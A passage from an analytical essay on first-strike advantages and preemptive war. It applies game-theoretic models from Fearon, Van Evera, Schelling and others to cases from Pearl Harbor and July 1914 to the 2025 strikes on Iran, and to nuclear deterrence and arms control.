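Surprise mattered to the Japanese navy. Stephen Van Evera (1999), in *Causes of War*, quotes Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto's hope to "decide the fate of the war on the very first day". Yamamoto made his support for the war conditional on approval of the attack on Pearl Harbor. But the value of surprise explains how Japan began the war better than why it wanted one. An American oil embargo threatened to cripple Japan's war in China, and Japanese leaders planned to conquer Southeast Asia for its oil. They attacked Pearl Harbor so that the American fleet could not interfere.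 RAND's study therefore classes the attack as opportunistic aggression, although it later lists the Pacific war among those that a major power started to prevent its own decline. Neither classification implies that Japan attacked because it expected an American attack within days.

In the running example, the embargo lowers P, the value of peace to Japan. Suppose it cut P from 10 to 5, while a successful surprise attack was still worth 8. Japan would then have attacked even a United States it knew to be peaceful. Surprise may still have been necessary. If an attack without surprise had been worth only 4, Japan would have done better to live with the embargo. Greer's claim is plausible if it means only that the embargo supplied the reason for war and the chance of a surprise attack made war look better than living with the embargo.

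The attack also shows how easily a government can overestimate F. None of the American carriers was in harbour that morning, so even attacking in peacetime did not guarantee finding the ships that mattered most. Winning the first battle may also do little to change who wins the war, especially against a country with far more industry.

Greer now worries about the Western Pacific, where Chinese missiles could reach American bases in Japan in less than seven minutes. He cites a 2017 study by Thomas Shugart and Javier Gonzalez that models a surprise attack on those bases. In the model, the first salvo sinks every American ship in Yokosuka harbour, destroys the main fuel depots and command centres, and craters the runways. A second destroys the aircraft stranded on the ground. Greer admits that the model may overstate the damage, because the Americans could spread their aircraft among Japan's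 many airports and China would have to save some missiles for Japanese and Taiwanese targets.

The same missiles give the Americans a reason to strike first. After a small clash in the South China Sea, commanders who expected a full attack might press for permission to strike. In a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese leaders would not know whether the United States meant to intervene, and might attack American forces in case it did.

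Both scenarios rest on the preemptive motive, W − S. If being struck alone would be very damaging, the belief threshold is low, and a minor clash could push a government's fear of attack past it. But Greer's argument doesn't imply that either country would attack a rival it trusted. He says himself that "Tactics need not drive strategy, much less policy."

### When no peaceful settlement can hold

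In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) derived an exact condition for how large a first-strike advantage must be to rule out peace altogether. He started by asking why states fight at all, since war is costly and there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer. He compares states that gain by striking first to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer a quiet life to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone.

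Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1, such as a territory they can divide. In peace, A has share x and B has the rest, 1 − x. If they fight, the winner takes everything, but the war reduces A's payoff by a and B's by b. Let p₁ be A's chance of winning if A attacks first, and p₂ its chance of winning if B attacks first.

By attacking first, A can expect p₁ − a. It will leave the settlement alone only if

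x ≥ p₁ − a.

If B attacks first, it wins with probability 1 − p₂ and can expect 1 − p₂ − b. It will leave the settlement alone only if 1 − x is at least that much, which is the same as

x ≤ p₂ + b.

A share x can satisfy both conditions only if p₁ − a is no greater than p₂ + b, or

p₁ − p₂ ≤ a + b.

The left side is how much A's chance of winning improves when A attacks first instead of second. Peace is possible only if this improvement is no larger than the two sides' combined costs of war.

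Suppose p₁ = 0.7, p₂ = 0.4 and war costs each side 0.1. A will attack unless it has at least 0.6 of the territory, and B will attack if A has more than 0.5, so no division satisfies both. If war costs each side 0.2 instead, A needs only 0.5 and B will let it have up to 0.6, so any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.6 can hold.

The condition connects to the games described earlier. Suppose A has 0.55 of the territory and a 0.55 chance of winning if both attack at once. The table gives A's payoffs. B's payoffs are different numbers but rank in the same order.

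| Cost of war to each side | P | F | W | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 | Stag hunt |

When the losses from war would be small, both sides would still rather keep this division than fight, but each would do even better by attacking while the other kept the peace. With larger losses, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful rival.

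Fearon's condition guarantees only that a settlement can hold if each side trusts the other. In the second row of the table, the belief threshold is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.15), or 25 per cent, so A should strike if it thinks B is more likely than that to attack. Fearon does not consider this a serious danger, because he thinks two states in a stag hunt could easily solve their problem by talking. This seems too quick, since Baliga and Sjöström showed that talk is much less reliable when each side suspects that the other might be a committed attacker, and Fearon himself holds that states often have good reason to hide what they want.

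The condition also requires that going first improve the attacker's chance of winning. If it only reduces the attacker's losses, both sides will still prefer some division to war. A's chance of winning is then the same whoever attacks, so to avoid war A will accept a share slightly smaller than that chance, and B will let A have a share slightly larger. Some weapons make total victory and total defeat both more likely and stalemate less likely. Fearon argues that such weapons can even make war less likely, because states that care most about survival will not want to take the risk.

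Robert Powell (2006) traces wars of this kind, and several other kinds, to large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power. A successful first strike causes such a shift, sometimes within a morning.

Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has ever been large enough to rule out every settlement. If it had, leaders would have reasoned that one side would want to attack whatever settlement the two sides reached. He finds no such reasoning even in July 1914, when many leaders held extreme views about the value of moving first. They had already lived at peace for years with the same weapons. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a teaching page on Fearon's model, also concludes that first-strike advantages rarely outweigh the costs of war.

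A smaller advantage can still make war more likely by leaving less room for agreement. Suppose that each side loses 0.1 by fighting and that A's chance of winning is 0.55 whoever attacks. Neither side then gains by attacking if A's share is between 0.45 and 0.65. If going first raises A's chance to 0.6 and going second lowers it to 0.5, A's share must be between 0.5 and 0.6, which is half the range. Two governments that are unsure of each other's strength, or that are arguing over something hard to divide, are less likely to agree on a share within the narrower range.

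### How often do states preempt?

The best-known count supports Fearon's doubts. It comes from the political scientist Dan Reiter's 1995 article *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth: Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen*. According to Richard Betts's essay *Striking First* (2003), Reiter counted only three preemptive wars in the past century: the First World War, China's intervention in the Korean War in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967.

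Betts thinks only Israel's attack in 1967 was clearly right. China feared that American forces would move against it once they reached its border, but Betts thinks they almost certainly would not have. He calls the First World War the best example of how preemption can end in catastrophe.

Several things seem to hold leaders back. RAND's study, citing Reiter, notes that aggressors try to hide their plans to achieve surprise. The intended victim may therefore not know there is anything to preempt. Betts adds that a state that sees its rival preparing for war can rarely tell whether the rival means to attack or is only frightened. Starting a war is certain to do harm, even though the enemy might never have attacked. A state that strikes first may also lose the sympathy of its allies and its own public, which is why Israel chose to wait in October 1973. According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*,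 moral aversion to starting wars was probably the main reason the United States did not exploit its nuclear monopoly after 1945.

A broader count gives a very different impression. Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, used existing databases to classify the 79 major interstate wars from 1816 to 1997. He counted a war as preemptive or preventive if a state content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. His best estimate is that 29 per cent of the wars, or about 23, were of this kind, with a range of 19 to 33 per cent depending on the coding rules. The share was higher after 1945 than in the nineteenth century.

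Lindley's total does not contradict Reiter's, because it does not separate preemptive wars from preventive ones. The databases do not record how imminent a threat was, and most of his cases may well be preventive. He also found that the states that started these wars had, on average, less than half the power of the states they attacked, which he reads as a sign of desperation. By contrast, states that went to war to change the existing order were usually at least twice as strong as their victims.

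To know how dangerous a first-strike advantage is, one would have to count both the preemptive wars and the crises in which leaders saw the advantage but did not strike. Three preemptive wars would be a high number if only five crises had involved a large first-strike advantage, but a low number if five hundred had.

### Van Evera's wider case

Van Evera agrees that the mechanism Schelling described, in which each side fears the other's fear, is very rare. He found one weak example in his survey of history. But he thinks critics have looked for the wrong thing. He thinks some seven major wars since 1740 plausibly grew out of a real or imagined advantage in moving first, either by attacking or by mobilising. These are Reiter's three wars, the War of the Austrian Succession, Germany's attack on Norway in 1940, and the Arab-Israeli wars of 1956 and 1973.

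The list is longer because Van Evera counts more ways for the advantage to cause a war. The advantage can tempt a state that wants to attack anyway, and it can cut diplomacy short. He considers secrecy the greatest danger. A state that needs surprise cannot say what it would fight for, because a clear threat would warn the enemy to prepare or strike first. It may also hide its strength, and its rival then feels safe refusing to compromise.

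Frederick the Great of Prussia attacked Austria in 1740 without first asking Austria for what he wanted. His advisers thought Austria might agree, but asking would have put it on guard. Before the 1973 war, Egyptian officials planted stories in the Western press that their forces were not ready and that their missiles hardly worked. The stories helped Egypt surprise Israel, but before the attack they also gave Israel less reason to return the land Egypt wanted.

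Secrecy also protects bad plans from criticism. The Japanese navy did not tell the Liaison Conference, the government's top decision-making body, about the plan to attack Pearl Harbor. Some of the officials who had not been told said after the war that they would have opposed it.

Van Evera tests his theory most fully on Korea. In October 1950 General Douglas MacArthur's forces were racing north towards the Chinese border in two columns, separated by mountains and strung out along narrow roads. Until the middle of the month, Chinese leaders had warned the United States to stay out of North Korea. When they saw how exposed the columns were, they went almost silent. Chinese troops fought briefly and then disappeared. On 21 November they released 27 wounded American prisoners to make it look as if they were short of supplies and retreating. Five days later they attacked in force and inflicted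 what Van Evera calls the worst ground defeat in American military history.

The change in Chinese behaviour is good evidence that a first-strike advantage leads states to hide their intentions, but weaker evidence that the advantage caused the war. Mao Zedong decided to intervene between 2 and 13 October, when he still planned to hold a defensive line and attack perhaps six months later. The opportunity for surprise came after that decision, so it affected how and when China fought more than whether it did. Van Evera replies that President Truman might have found a way to withdraw from North Korea if he had known how large a war was coming. That is possible, but both Truman and Mao would have had to change course.

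Van Evera argues that moving first seldom brings much reward, but that governments often believe it does and act on that belief. He therefore disagrees with Fearon less than he seems to. Both think that a large first-strike advantage is rare and that a smaller or imagined one can make other causes of war worse. Van Evera thinks this has happened often enough to explain a good deal of history.

### July 1914

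The First World War is the hardest case to classify, because leaders had both preemptive and preventive reasons. Austria-Hungary threatened Serbia after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, and Russia supported Serbia. On 30 July Russia ordered general mobilisation, partly because its leaders feared that Germany would otherwise gain time to prepare in secret. False reports that Germany was already mobilising added to the pressure.

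Russian leaders did not know that German mobilisation meant immediate war. Russia could mobilise and wait, but Germany's secret plan called for its standing forces to attack Belgium as soon as mobilisation began.

Russia's decision also cut off negotiations that had made some progress. Diplomats were discussing a "Halt in Belgrade", under which Austrian troops would occupy the Serbian capital and go no further. The British government and the German kaiser had endorsed the idea by 29 July, and the Russian foreign minister endorsed something similar the next day. Van Evera cites the historian Luigi Albertini, who thought an agreement would probably have followed if Russia had waited longer.

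In an earlier article, Van Evera went further and called the "cult of the offensive", the prewar belief that attackers had a great advantage, a principal cause of the war. Fearon gives this belief a smaller role. He points out that leaders worried little about moving first until late in the crisis. Even then, they had political reasons to wait. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted Russia to look like the aggressor because he needed the Social Democrats' support at home and hoped Britain would stay out.

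German leaders also believed that Russia would soon be too strong to defeat. RAND's study notes that they overestimated how fast it was growing. Fearon's model of preventive war shows why such a belief is dangerous even if nobody expects Russia to attack.

Suppose a declining state and a rising one dispute something worth 1 a year, and each year counts for 0.9 as much as the year before. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize for good, which is worth 10 today. The declining state has a 60 per cent chance of winning now and 30 per cent from next year on, and it loses 1 by fighting. If it attacks now, it can expect 6 − 1 = 5. If it waits, the rising state can offer it at most the whole prize this year, worth 1. From next year the rising state will be strong enough to demand 0.8 of the prize each year, leaving the declining state 0.2 a year, which is worth 1.8 today. Waiting therefore brings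 at most 1 + 1.8 = 2.8.

Both states would be better off if the rising one could commit to keeping its later demands modest, but it cannot. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, rather than a later attack. Germany and Austria had a similar fear about what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans.

Fearon does not think that the advantage in moving first alone produced the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. It made them more willing to take the risk, so it helps explain why the last days of the crisis went so badly, but it explains much less about why there was a crisis at all.

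### The Six-Day War

RAND's study calls Israel's attack of June 1967 arguably the only unambiguously preemptive war of the twentieth century. Egypt had closed the Strait of Tiran to Israeli shipping, and Arab leaders were talking openly of war. On the eve of the attack, Defence Minister Moshe Dayan told Prime Minister Levi Eshkol that Egypt was eager to strike first and that letting it do so would be fatal.

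Israel also could not afford to wait long economically. Betts explains that it could match the Arab armies only by calling up its reserves, and that keeping so many workers in uniform for long would wreck its economy. Israel's borders also left it little room to retreat if a defence failed. The payoff S was therefore very low, and P fell with every week of mobilisation.

Even here the motives were mixed. Van Evera notes that Israeli air force commanders favoured war partly because they were confident of destroying Egypt's air force by surprise, which would have been a reason to attack whatever Egypt intended. Egypt may not have been about to attack. Menachem Begin, who had been in the Israeli cabinet in 1967, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troop concentrations did not prove that President Gamal Abdel Nasser was about to do so.

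Nasser had taken his risks wrongly expecting the United States to make Israel give back any land it captured, as it had after the war of 1956. Israel attacked before anyone could correct him. Van Evera counts this among the harms of haste, although no one can know whether Nasser would have backed down if he had understood the American position.

A state can thus have strong reasons to preempt and still be wrong about its rival. Israeli leaders had to judge the danger from what they could see in June 1967. With S so low, even a moderate chance of an Egyptian attack could have justified striking first.

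### The strikes on Iran

Israel's military called its attack on Iran in June 2025 preemptive, but the reasons Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu gave were mostly preventive. He said Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and could build a weapon within a year, perhaps a few months. He was arguing for fighting now instead of later, before Iran had a weapon. When American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June, President Donald Trump likewise said the aim was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium.

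Israel's best reply is that it might not have had another chance. RAND's study, discussing Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor, explains that a threat may be years away even though the chance to stop it may soon be gone. That can explain why a government acts today, but it does not mean that the other side is about to attack. For this reason Terry Gill, the military lawyer, thought the strikes of 2025 had more in common with preventive war.

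Another defence is that Israel and Iran were already at war, since they had fired missiles at each other in 2024. The attack would then be part of an existing war, like a carrier strike, and neither label would fit. But the two countries had not openly attacked each other for more than seven months, and Israel's leaders, unlike the admirals of 1942, could have chosen to let that continue. They therefore had a peace of some kind to lose.

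American officials had made the preventive argument before. Military Strategy Magazine reports that Defense Secretary William Perry urged President Bill Clinton in 1994 to order air strikes on North Korea's nuclear facilities. Perry warned that an attack would be more dangerous in two to three years, when North Korea would be making a dozen bombs a year.

Such an argument assumes that a strike will remove the threat or at least delay it for a long time. Betts doubts that the Osirak raid did either. It is unclear whether Iraq had begun to build the facilities needed to turn the reactor's output into a bomb, and within a decade it had found another route by enriching uranium. He finds it hard to say whether the raid slowed Iraq's programme or spurred it on. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again at the end of February 2026, eight months after the first strikes.

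This time Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave a reason that was preemptive in form. He said the United States knew Israel was going to attack, expected Iran to respond by hitting American forces, and struck first to reduce American casualties. If Iranian retaliation was certain, W − S was a good reason for the United States not to wait. But the danger Rubio described came from an attack by an American ally, so if Washington could have persuaded Israel to hold back, it could have removed that danger without striking.

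## Can repeated play sustain restraint when one strike may remove the rival?

Rivals usually have to choose many times whether to strike or hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma that two sides play only once, each should strike. If they expect to meet again, a side that strikes today may face a hostile rival for years, and its losses over those years can outweigh the gain from surprise.

### Punishment in an ordinary repeated game

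Suppose the two sides play the running example with F = 12 every year. Each uses a grim trigger, holding back until the rival strikes and then striking every year after that. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of a payoff of 1 next year. If both sides hold back, each gets 10 every year, which is worth 10 / (1 − δ) in total, or 100 if δ is 0.9. A side that strikes gets 12 this year and 3 in every later year, which is worth 12 + 27 = 39 at the same δ, so it does better to hold back.

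Holding back is at least as good as striking whenever δ is at least (F − P) / (F − W), which here is 2/9, or about 0.22. The threat is credible because, against a rival who will strike every year, striking brings 3 a year and holding back brings 0. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems, which show that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself.

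Repeated play can sustain restraint only if the players do not know which round will be the last. *Backward Induction for Repeated Games* (2018) notes that if the number of rounds is fixed, the only subgame perfect equilibrium is for both to strike every time. Nobody can punish a strike in the last round, so both strike then. They therefore have nothing to lose by striking in the round before, and so on back to the first.

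All this assumes that the victim can still hit back next year. Suppose instead that a strike has some chance of removing a peaceful rival for good. If the strike fails, the attacker gets 3 a year from then on, as before. The table gives the lowest discount factor at which holding back is the better choice. This threshold depends on whether a year without the rival is worth 10 to the attacker, the same as peace, or 12.

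| Chance that the strike removes the rival | A year without the rival is worth 10 | A year without the rival is worth 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 0.74 | None |
| 100% | None | None |

If removing the rival brings no lasting benefit, a patient side will hold back unless the strike is certain to succeed. If it does bring a lasting benefit, even the most patient side will strike once the chance of success reaches seven in nine. The attacker then expects at least the 10 that peace would have brought in each later year, plus the extra 2 from the surprise.

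Repeated punishment works better against arming than against a first strike, because a country whose rival builds weapons can still build its own. *Arms Races and War* (Balsgaard 2016) adds repetition to Baliga and Sjöström's model of two governments that each fear the other may be an aggressor. It finds that the fear of setting off an arms race can restrain even aggressive governments, and suggests that this helps explain why so few countries have built nuclear weapons. In the model, a larger share of pacifist governments makes cooperation less likely, because an aggressor is then less likely to meet a rival who will respond.

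### Games with ruin

Mathematicians began studying contests that can eliminate a player soon after the Second World War. In *On Games of Survival*, Milnor and Shapley (1956) studied two gamblers who repeat a zero-sum game until one runs out of money. They noted that "to save oneself and to destroy one's opponent are somewhat different objectives", because the game may never end. In some of their examples, each gambler has a defensive strategy that avoids any unfavourable bet. Whether the gamblers should use it depends on how much each values an outcome in which both survive.

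According to *Oligopolistic Equilibrium and Financial Constraints* (Beviá, Corchón and Yasuda, 2015), each player in Rubinstein and Rosenthal's *Repeated two-player games with ruin* (1984) regards the other's ruin as the best outcome and its own as the worst. The players do not discount the future, so impatience cannot explain why they would fight. This ranking of outcomes puts F above P from the start, and only the danger of being ruined can hold a player back.

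Beviá and colleagues study two firms, either of which goes bankrupt if it makes a loss. A firm with lower costs can flood the market until the price falls below its rival's costs but not its own. This reduces its profit now and gives it a monopoly later. The firm will think this worthwhile only if it is patient, so patience undermines restraint here, whereas it supports restraint in the ordinary repeated game.

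Restraint becomes possible again if neither firm can bankrupt the other without also bankrupting itself, much as in mutual assured destruction. Patient firms can then punish a violation with several periods of zero profit before returning to cooperation.

Cooperation can also fail when neither firm has a permanent advantage. *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* (Wiseman, 2016) presents a model in which firms' financial strength rises and falls at random, and the stronger firm is more likely to win a price war. Suppose two firms share a market worth 1, and whichever is stronger has a 60 per cent chance of driving out the other. If the firms are very patient, the losses during a price war are negligible to them, so the stronger one will not accept less than 0.6 of the market. But if it waits, its rival will eventually become stronger and demand 0.6, leaving it 0.4. It therefore attacks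 at once. The weaker firm would promise it a larger share to prevent the attack, but would break the promise after becoming stronger.

Wiseman cites the steamboat trade between New Jersey and Manhattan in the 1820s as an example. Cornelius Vanderbilt's line cut its fare to zero and added a free dinner, until a competitor with less money collapsed. Wiseman also describes a model by Kawakami and Yoshida that is closer to a disarming first strike. In that model, whichever firm cuts its price first is certain to win, and patient firms cannot cooperate if the price war is short enough.

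These results hold only if the losses from fighting are small compared with what the winner gains. In one of Wiseman's examples, two firms sell to different customers, and together they can earn twice as much as either could alone. Each already earns as much from peace as it would from certain victory, so the argument for a price war fails. A nuclear war is likely to be much worse for the winner than a price war, because it would destroy much of what the two sides were fighting over.

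### Many years of peace and one war

The model of Chassang and Padro i Miquel suits rivals who would fight only one decisive war. In each period, both sides choose whether to attack. If neither does, each receives π and they choose again. If either attacks, peace ends permanently, and F, W and S now stand for everything a side receives from then on, including the effects of any retaliation. Zagare describes the Cold War in much the same way.

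Lasting peace is worth π + δπ + δ²π and so on, which adds up to π / (1 − δ). This total replaces P. If both sides know all the payoffs, peace is an equilibrium when

F ≤ π / (1 − δ).

With π = 1 and δ = 0.9, lasting peace is worth 10. If F is 8, W is 3 and S is 0, as in the stag hunt, peace can last because 10 is greater than F. W and S do not matter here, because each side knows that the other has no reason to attack.

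Now suppose that the value of peace varies slightly from period to period, and that each side estimates it with a small private error. Each side attacks if its estimate falls below some cutoff. A side whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff cannot tell whether its rival's is slightly higher or slightly lower, so it has to treat the rival as equally likely to attack or hold back. When the two sides are alike, peace can survive only if

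π / (1 − δ) − F > W − S.

This is the test for risk dominance, with the value of lasting peace in place of P. In the example, the left side is 2 and the right side is 3, so both rivals attack immediately.

At δ = 0.9, the later periods of peace are worth 9 today. Suppose both sides planned to hold back whenever they estimated this period's peace to be worth at least a cutoff of 0.5. A side with an estimate of 0.5 would expect 4.75 from holding back and 5.5 from attacking, so it would attack. A rival with a slightly higher estimate would then have more reason to attack too. This reasoning stops only at a cutoff of 2, where both choices are worth 5.5. Since this period's peace is worth about 1, both sides' estimates are well below that cutoff. More accurate estimates don't help, because the cutoff stays at 2 however small the errors are.

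| Discount factor | Value of lasting peace | Peace possible if both know the payoffs (at least 8) | Peace possible with private estimates (more than 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 6.7 | No | No |
| 0.90 | 10.0 | Yes | No |
| 0.92 | 12.5 | Yes | Yes |

Peace becomes possible at a discount factor of 0.875 if both sides know the payoffs, but only above about 0.91 if they rely on private estimates. Even then, peace is not certain, because attacking is still the best response to an attack and so mutual attack remains an equilibrium.

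In Baliga and Sjöström's model, fear spreads because a rival could be anything from a near-aggressor to a near-pacifist. In the model discussed here, fear spreads even though the two sides are nearly certain about each other, because each worries that the other has seen slightly worse news. This also requires a small chance that peace is worth so little that a side would attack even a rival it trusted. If two governments rely mostly on the same public information, they have less reason to worry about each other's private conclusions, and the easier condition for peace may be more accurate.

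### Weapons, unequal strength and peacekeepers

When both sides know the payoffs, peace has to be worth at least F. When equally strong sides have only private estimates of the payoffs, peace has to be worth more than F + W − S. The same change in payoffs can therefore make peace easier in one case and harder in the other. The table compares three illustrative sets of payoffs for sides with equal arsenals.

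| Weapons on both sides | F | W | S | Needed if both know the payoffs | Needed with private estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 8 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| Intermediate | 7 | 2 | −4 | 7 | 13 |
| Very destructive | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 |

More weapons lower F, so they always make peace easier when both sides know the payoffs. When each side has only a private estimate of the payoffs, more weapons make peace harder if they hurt the victim of a surprise attack much more than they hurt anyone else. This can happen with weapons of intermediate power, because the attacker strikes at full strength and faces only a weakened reply. If the weapons are destructive enough, even a weakened reply ruins the attacker, and it no longer matters who struck first.

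Nuclear weapons therefore deter an attack only if some of them would survive it. In one version of the model, a surprise attack reduces the victim's usable arsenal by a fixed proportion. If it reduced the arsenal to nothing, a rival with a thousand weapons could do the attacker no more harm than a rival with ten, so a larger arsenal would not deter an attack. Chassang and Padro i Miquel offer their result as a way to reconcile the Cold War peace with the civil wars that semi-automatic weapons have fuelled in Africa, but they do not test it on data from either.

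Unequal strength makes peace harder to keep when both sides know the payoffs, because it raises the stronger side's F. But it can make peace easier when each side has only a private estimate of the payoffs, because both sides' preemptive motives may shrink. The stronger side has little to fear from being struck first, and the weaker side will lose badly whether or not it strikes first. Peace between unequal sides requires the product of their losses from attacking a peaceful rival to exceed the product of their preemptive motives.

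Suppose lasting peace is worth 10 to each side. Two equal sides with F = 8 and a preemptive motive of 3 fail this test, because subtracting F from 10 leaves 2 for each side, and 2 × 2 is less than 3 × 3. Now suppose the stronger side has F = 9, the weaker has F = 2, and each has a preemptive motive of 1. They pass, because 1 × 8 is greater than 1 × 1. But the stronger side will attack anyway if its F rises above 10. The weaker side therefore needs enough weapons to make an attack unattractive, even if it could never win.

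This seems to conflict with the worry in the early 1960s that American superiority might provoke a Soviet first strike. The two cases differ because an overwhelmingly weaker side in the model gains almost nothing by moving first, while a country that would lose its few nuclear missiles by waiting may gain a great deal if using them first would limit the damage it suffers.

Peacekeepers who arrive immediately would prevent war in either case, because the attacker would never gain from surprise. If they arrive late and both sides know the payoffs, they make peace harder to keep, because the attacker still benefits from surprise and then escapes the long war that would have punished it. In that case, outsiders would do best to promise never to intervene.

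When each side's estimates are private, late intervention can help by limiting how badly the victim of a surprise attack does. Suppose that in a later period of the war the first attacker would get 0.5 and its victim −0.5, while each side would get 0.2 if both had attacked together. Peacekeepers would impose a settlement worth 0.8 to each side. Before discounting, ending the war before that period raises F by 0.3 but reduces the preemptive motive by 0.7, so peace becomes easier to sustain. If the victim had recovered by then, the first attacker might get 0.3 and the victim 0.1, with each side still getting 0.2 if both had attacked together. The settlement would then raise F by 0.5 and reduce the preemptive motive by only 0.1. Late intervention is therefore most useful in wars where the victim's position keeps getting worse.

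A missile shield has similar mixed effects. The United States began deploying one in 2002, and Russia and China later condemned it as destabilising. American officials replied that it would only reduce the damage from an incoming strike. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008), in *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances*, point out that a shield also protects a country from retaliation after it has started a war. Suppose a shield is worth an extra 0.1 to its owner in each period of war. At δ = 0.9, the periods after the first strike add 0.9 to F, raising it from 8 to 8.9. The shield reduces its owner's preemptive motive only in the first period, and only if it helps more against a surprise attack than in a simultaneous exchange. For patient countries, the added temptation therefore usually outweighs the reassurance. An ally who helps a country only if it is attacked first gives reassurance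 without adding to the temptation.

Giacomello and Lambertini (2016), in *Defensive weapons and star wars*, object to models in which the punishment for a nuclear attack is endless war, since the first exchange might leave nobody able to continue. In their model, both sides fight one harsh round and then return to peace. If either side refuses to take part, the punishment lasts longer. Even this shorter punishment requires that the side attacked first can still fight. They find that equal shields leave the conditions for peace unchanged, while a shield on only one side makes peace harder to sustain.

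### How sure must an attacker be?

Nuclear retaliation delivers the whole punishment at once. Suppose peace is worth 10 to the attacker, a strike that completely disarms the rival is worth 12, and retaliation by any surviving weapons subtracts 20 from the attacker's payoff. If the chance of disarming the rival is d, the strike is worth 12 − 20(1 − d) on average, which is better than peace only when d is greater than 0.9. A strike with an 80 per cent chance of success is worth 8, and one with a 95 per cent chance is worth 11.

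In general, the attacker can accept a chance of retaliation no higher than (F − P) divided by the loss from retaliation, where F is the value of a clean strike. If that loss were 200 instead of 20, the attacker would have to be 99 per cent sure of success. Giacomello and Lambertini think American leaders were close to this position in the early Cold War, because even a slight chance of one Soviet weapon reaching the United States was enough to rule out a first strike.

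The 90 per cent figure assumes that the victim will fire any weapons that survive. If there is only a 50 per cent chance that it would, the required chance of disarming it falls to 80 per cent. Field's submarine commander, who sees no point in revenge, would therefore make a first strike more attractive even if his missiles survived it.

A high chance of destroying each missile does not guarantee a high chance of destroying them all. Suppose an attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. Its chance of destroying all of them is 90.4 per cent if there are ten, just enough to make the strike worthwhile, but 89.5 per cent if there are eleven, which is too low. If one blow to the command system could disable every missile, adding an eleventh would give much less protection.

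The threat of retaliation protects a country mainly from a rival that would have peace if it did not attack. A rival that is certain an attack is coming cannot have peace whatever it does, so a first strike with a 50 per cent chance of preventing that attack may be worth making, even though that chance is far below 90 per cent.

The chance of disarming a rival can also change over time, as financial strength does in Wiseman's model. At δ = 0.92, lasting peace was worth 12.5, which was enough to sustain it even when estimates were private. Now suppose that each year there is a 5 per cent chance that the rival will gain the ability to disarm this side and use that ability, leaving this side with S = 0. Each year of peace then counts for 0.92 × 0.95, or 0.874, as much as the year before. The value of peace falls to about 7.9, slightly less than the 8 from striking now, so this side would have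 a preventive reason to attack even though its rival cannot yet disarm it.

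## Which arrangements make restraint safer?

A government that fears a disarming strike can protect its weapons, agree to inspections or give itself more time to check an alarm, rather than attack first.

### Weapons that survive an attack

A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate severely after absorbing its rival's best first strike. Missile submarines provide this because a rival would have to find and destroy nearly all of them at once. They lower the rival's F, since an attacker must now expect retaliation. They also raise their owner's S, since the owner no longer loses its weapons by waiting.

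Suppose both sides in the stag hunt protect their weapons, so that F falls from 8 to 4 and S rises from 0 to 2, while P stays at 10 and W at 3. The belief threshold rises from 0.4 to 6 / (6 + 1), or about 0.86. A side that sees a 50 percent chance of an attack would have struck before, but now it should hold back.

American bombers of the 1950s had little protection on the ground. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter wrote that Western journalists had greatly overestimated how hard a Soviet surprise attack would be and vastly underestimated how hard it would be to retaliate.

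Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, distinguished disarmament, which tries to reduce the weapons on both sides, from measures against surprise attack, which try to keep retaliatory weapons safe. The second kind of measure might cost more than an arms race or require more weapons. It also reverses some ordinary moral judgements, because a missile that can hit a city but not another missile gives neither side a reason to strike first. Schelling compared two forces of this kind to an exchange of hostages.

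Submarines remain safe only while they are hard to find. Better methods of hunting submarines would raise F again, and a navy may develop them just to protect merchant ships. Schelling also noted that a submarine can approach an enemy's coast and attack the enemy's weapons without warning.

A second-strike capability also does little to protect allies. The essay *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* points out that the United States had promised to defend West Berlin, deep inside East Germany, against much larger conventional forces. If a nuclear war would destroy both superpowers, a threat to start one over Berlin is hard to believe. In July 1961 Schelling advised President Kennedy to plan for a "war of nerve", using a few nuclear weapons to frighten Soviet leaders rather than to win a battle. The Pentagon official Paul Nitze objected that if the Americans used three, the Soviets might use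 six, and the Americans would then use twelve. He thought one side would eventually prefer a full first strike.

### Limits that are too low

An agreement to cut weapons can make a disarming strike easier. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling imagines a country that can deter an attack only if 100 of its missiles would survive it. Each attacking missile has a 50 per cent chance of destroying its target, so firing one at every target destroys half of them on average, firing a second destroys half of the rest, and so on. The last column of the table assumes that a treaty allows both sides the same number of missiles.

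| Missiles each side may have | Share the attacker must destroy to leave 100 | Missiles it must fire | Missiles it must hide from inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | One half | 200 | 0 |
| 400 | Three quarters | 800 | 400 |
| 800 | Seven eighths | 2,400 | 1,600 |

If the treaty limits each side to 200 missiles, either side can cut the other to the minimum by firing all of them, and a few hidden missiles would cut it further. To do the same under a limit of 800, an attacker would have to hide twice as many missiles as it declared. Cheating therefore matters more when the limit is low, which is why Schelling doubted that a nearly disarmed world would feel safe.

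Larger arsenals would make an accidental war more destructive. They also offer less protection if each missile carries several warheads. If both sides have 800 missiles with three warheads each, either can fire 2,400 warheads without breaking the limit.

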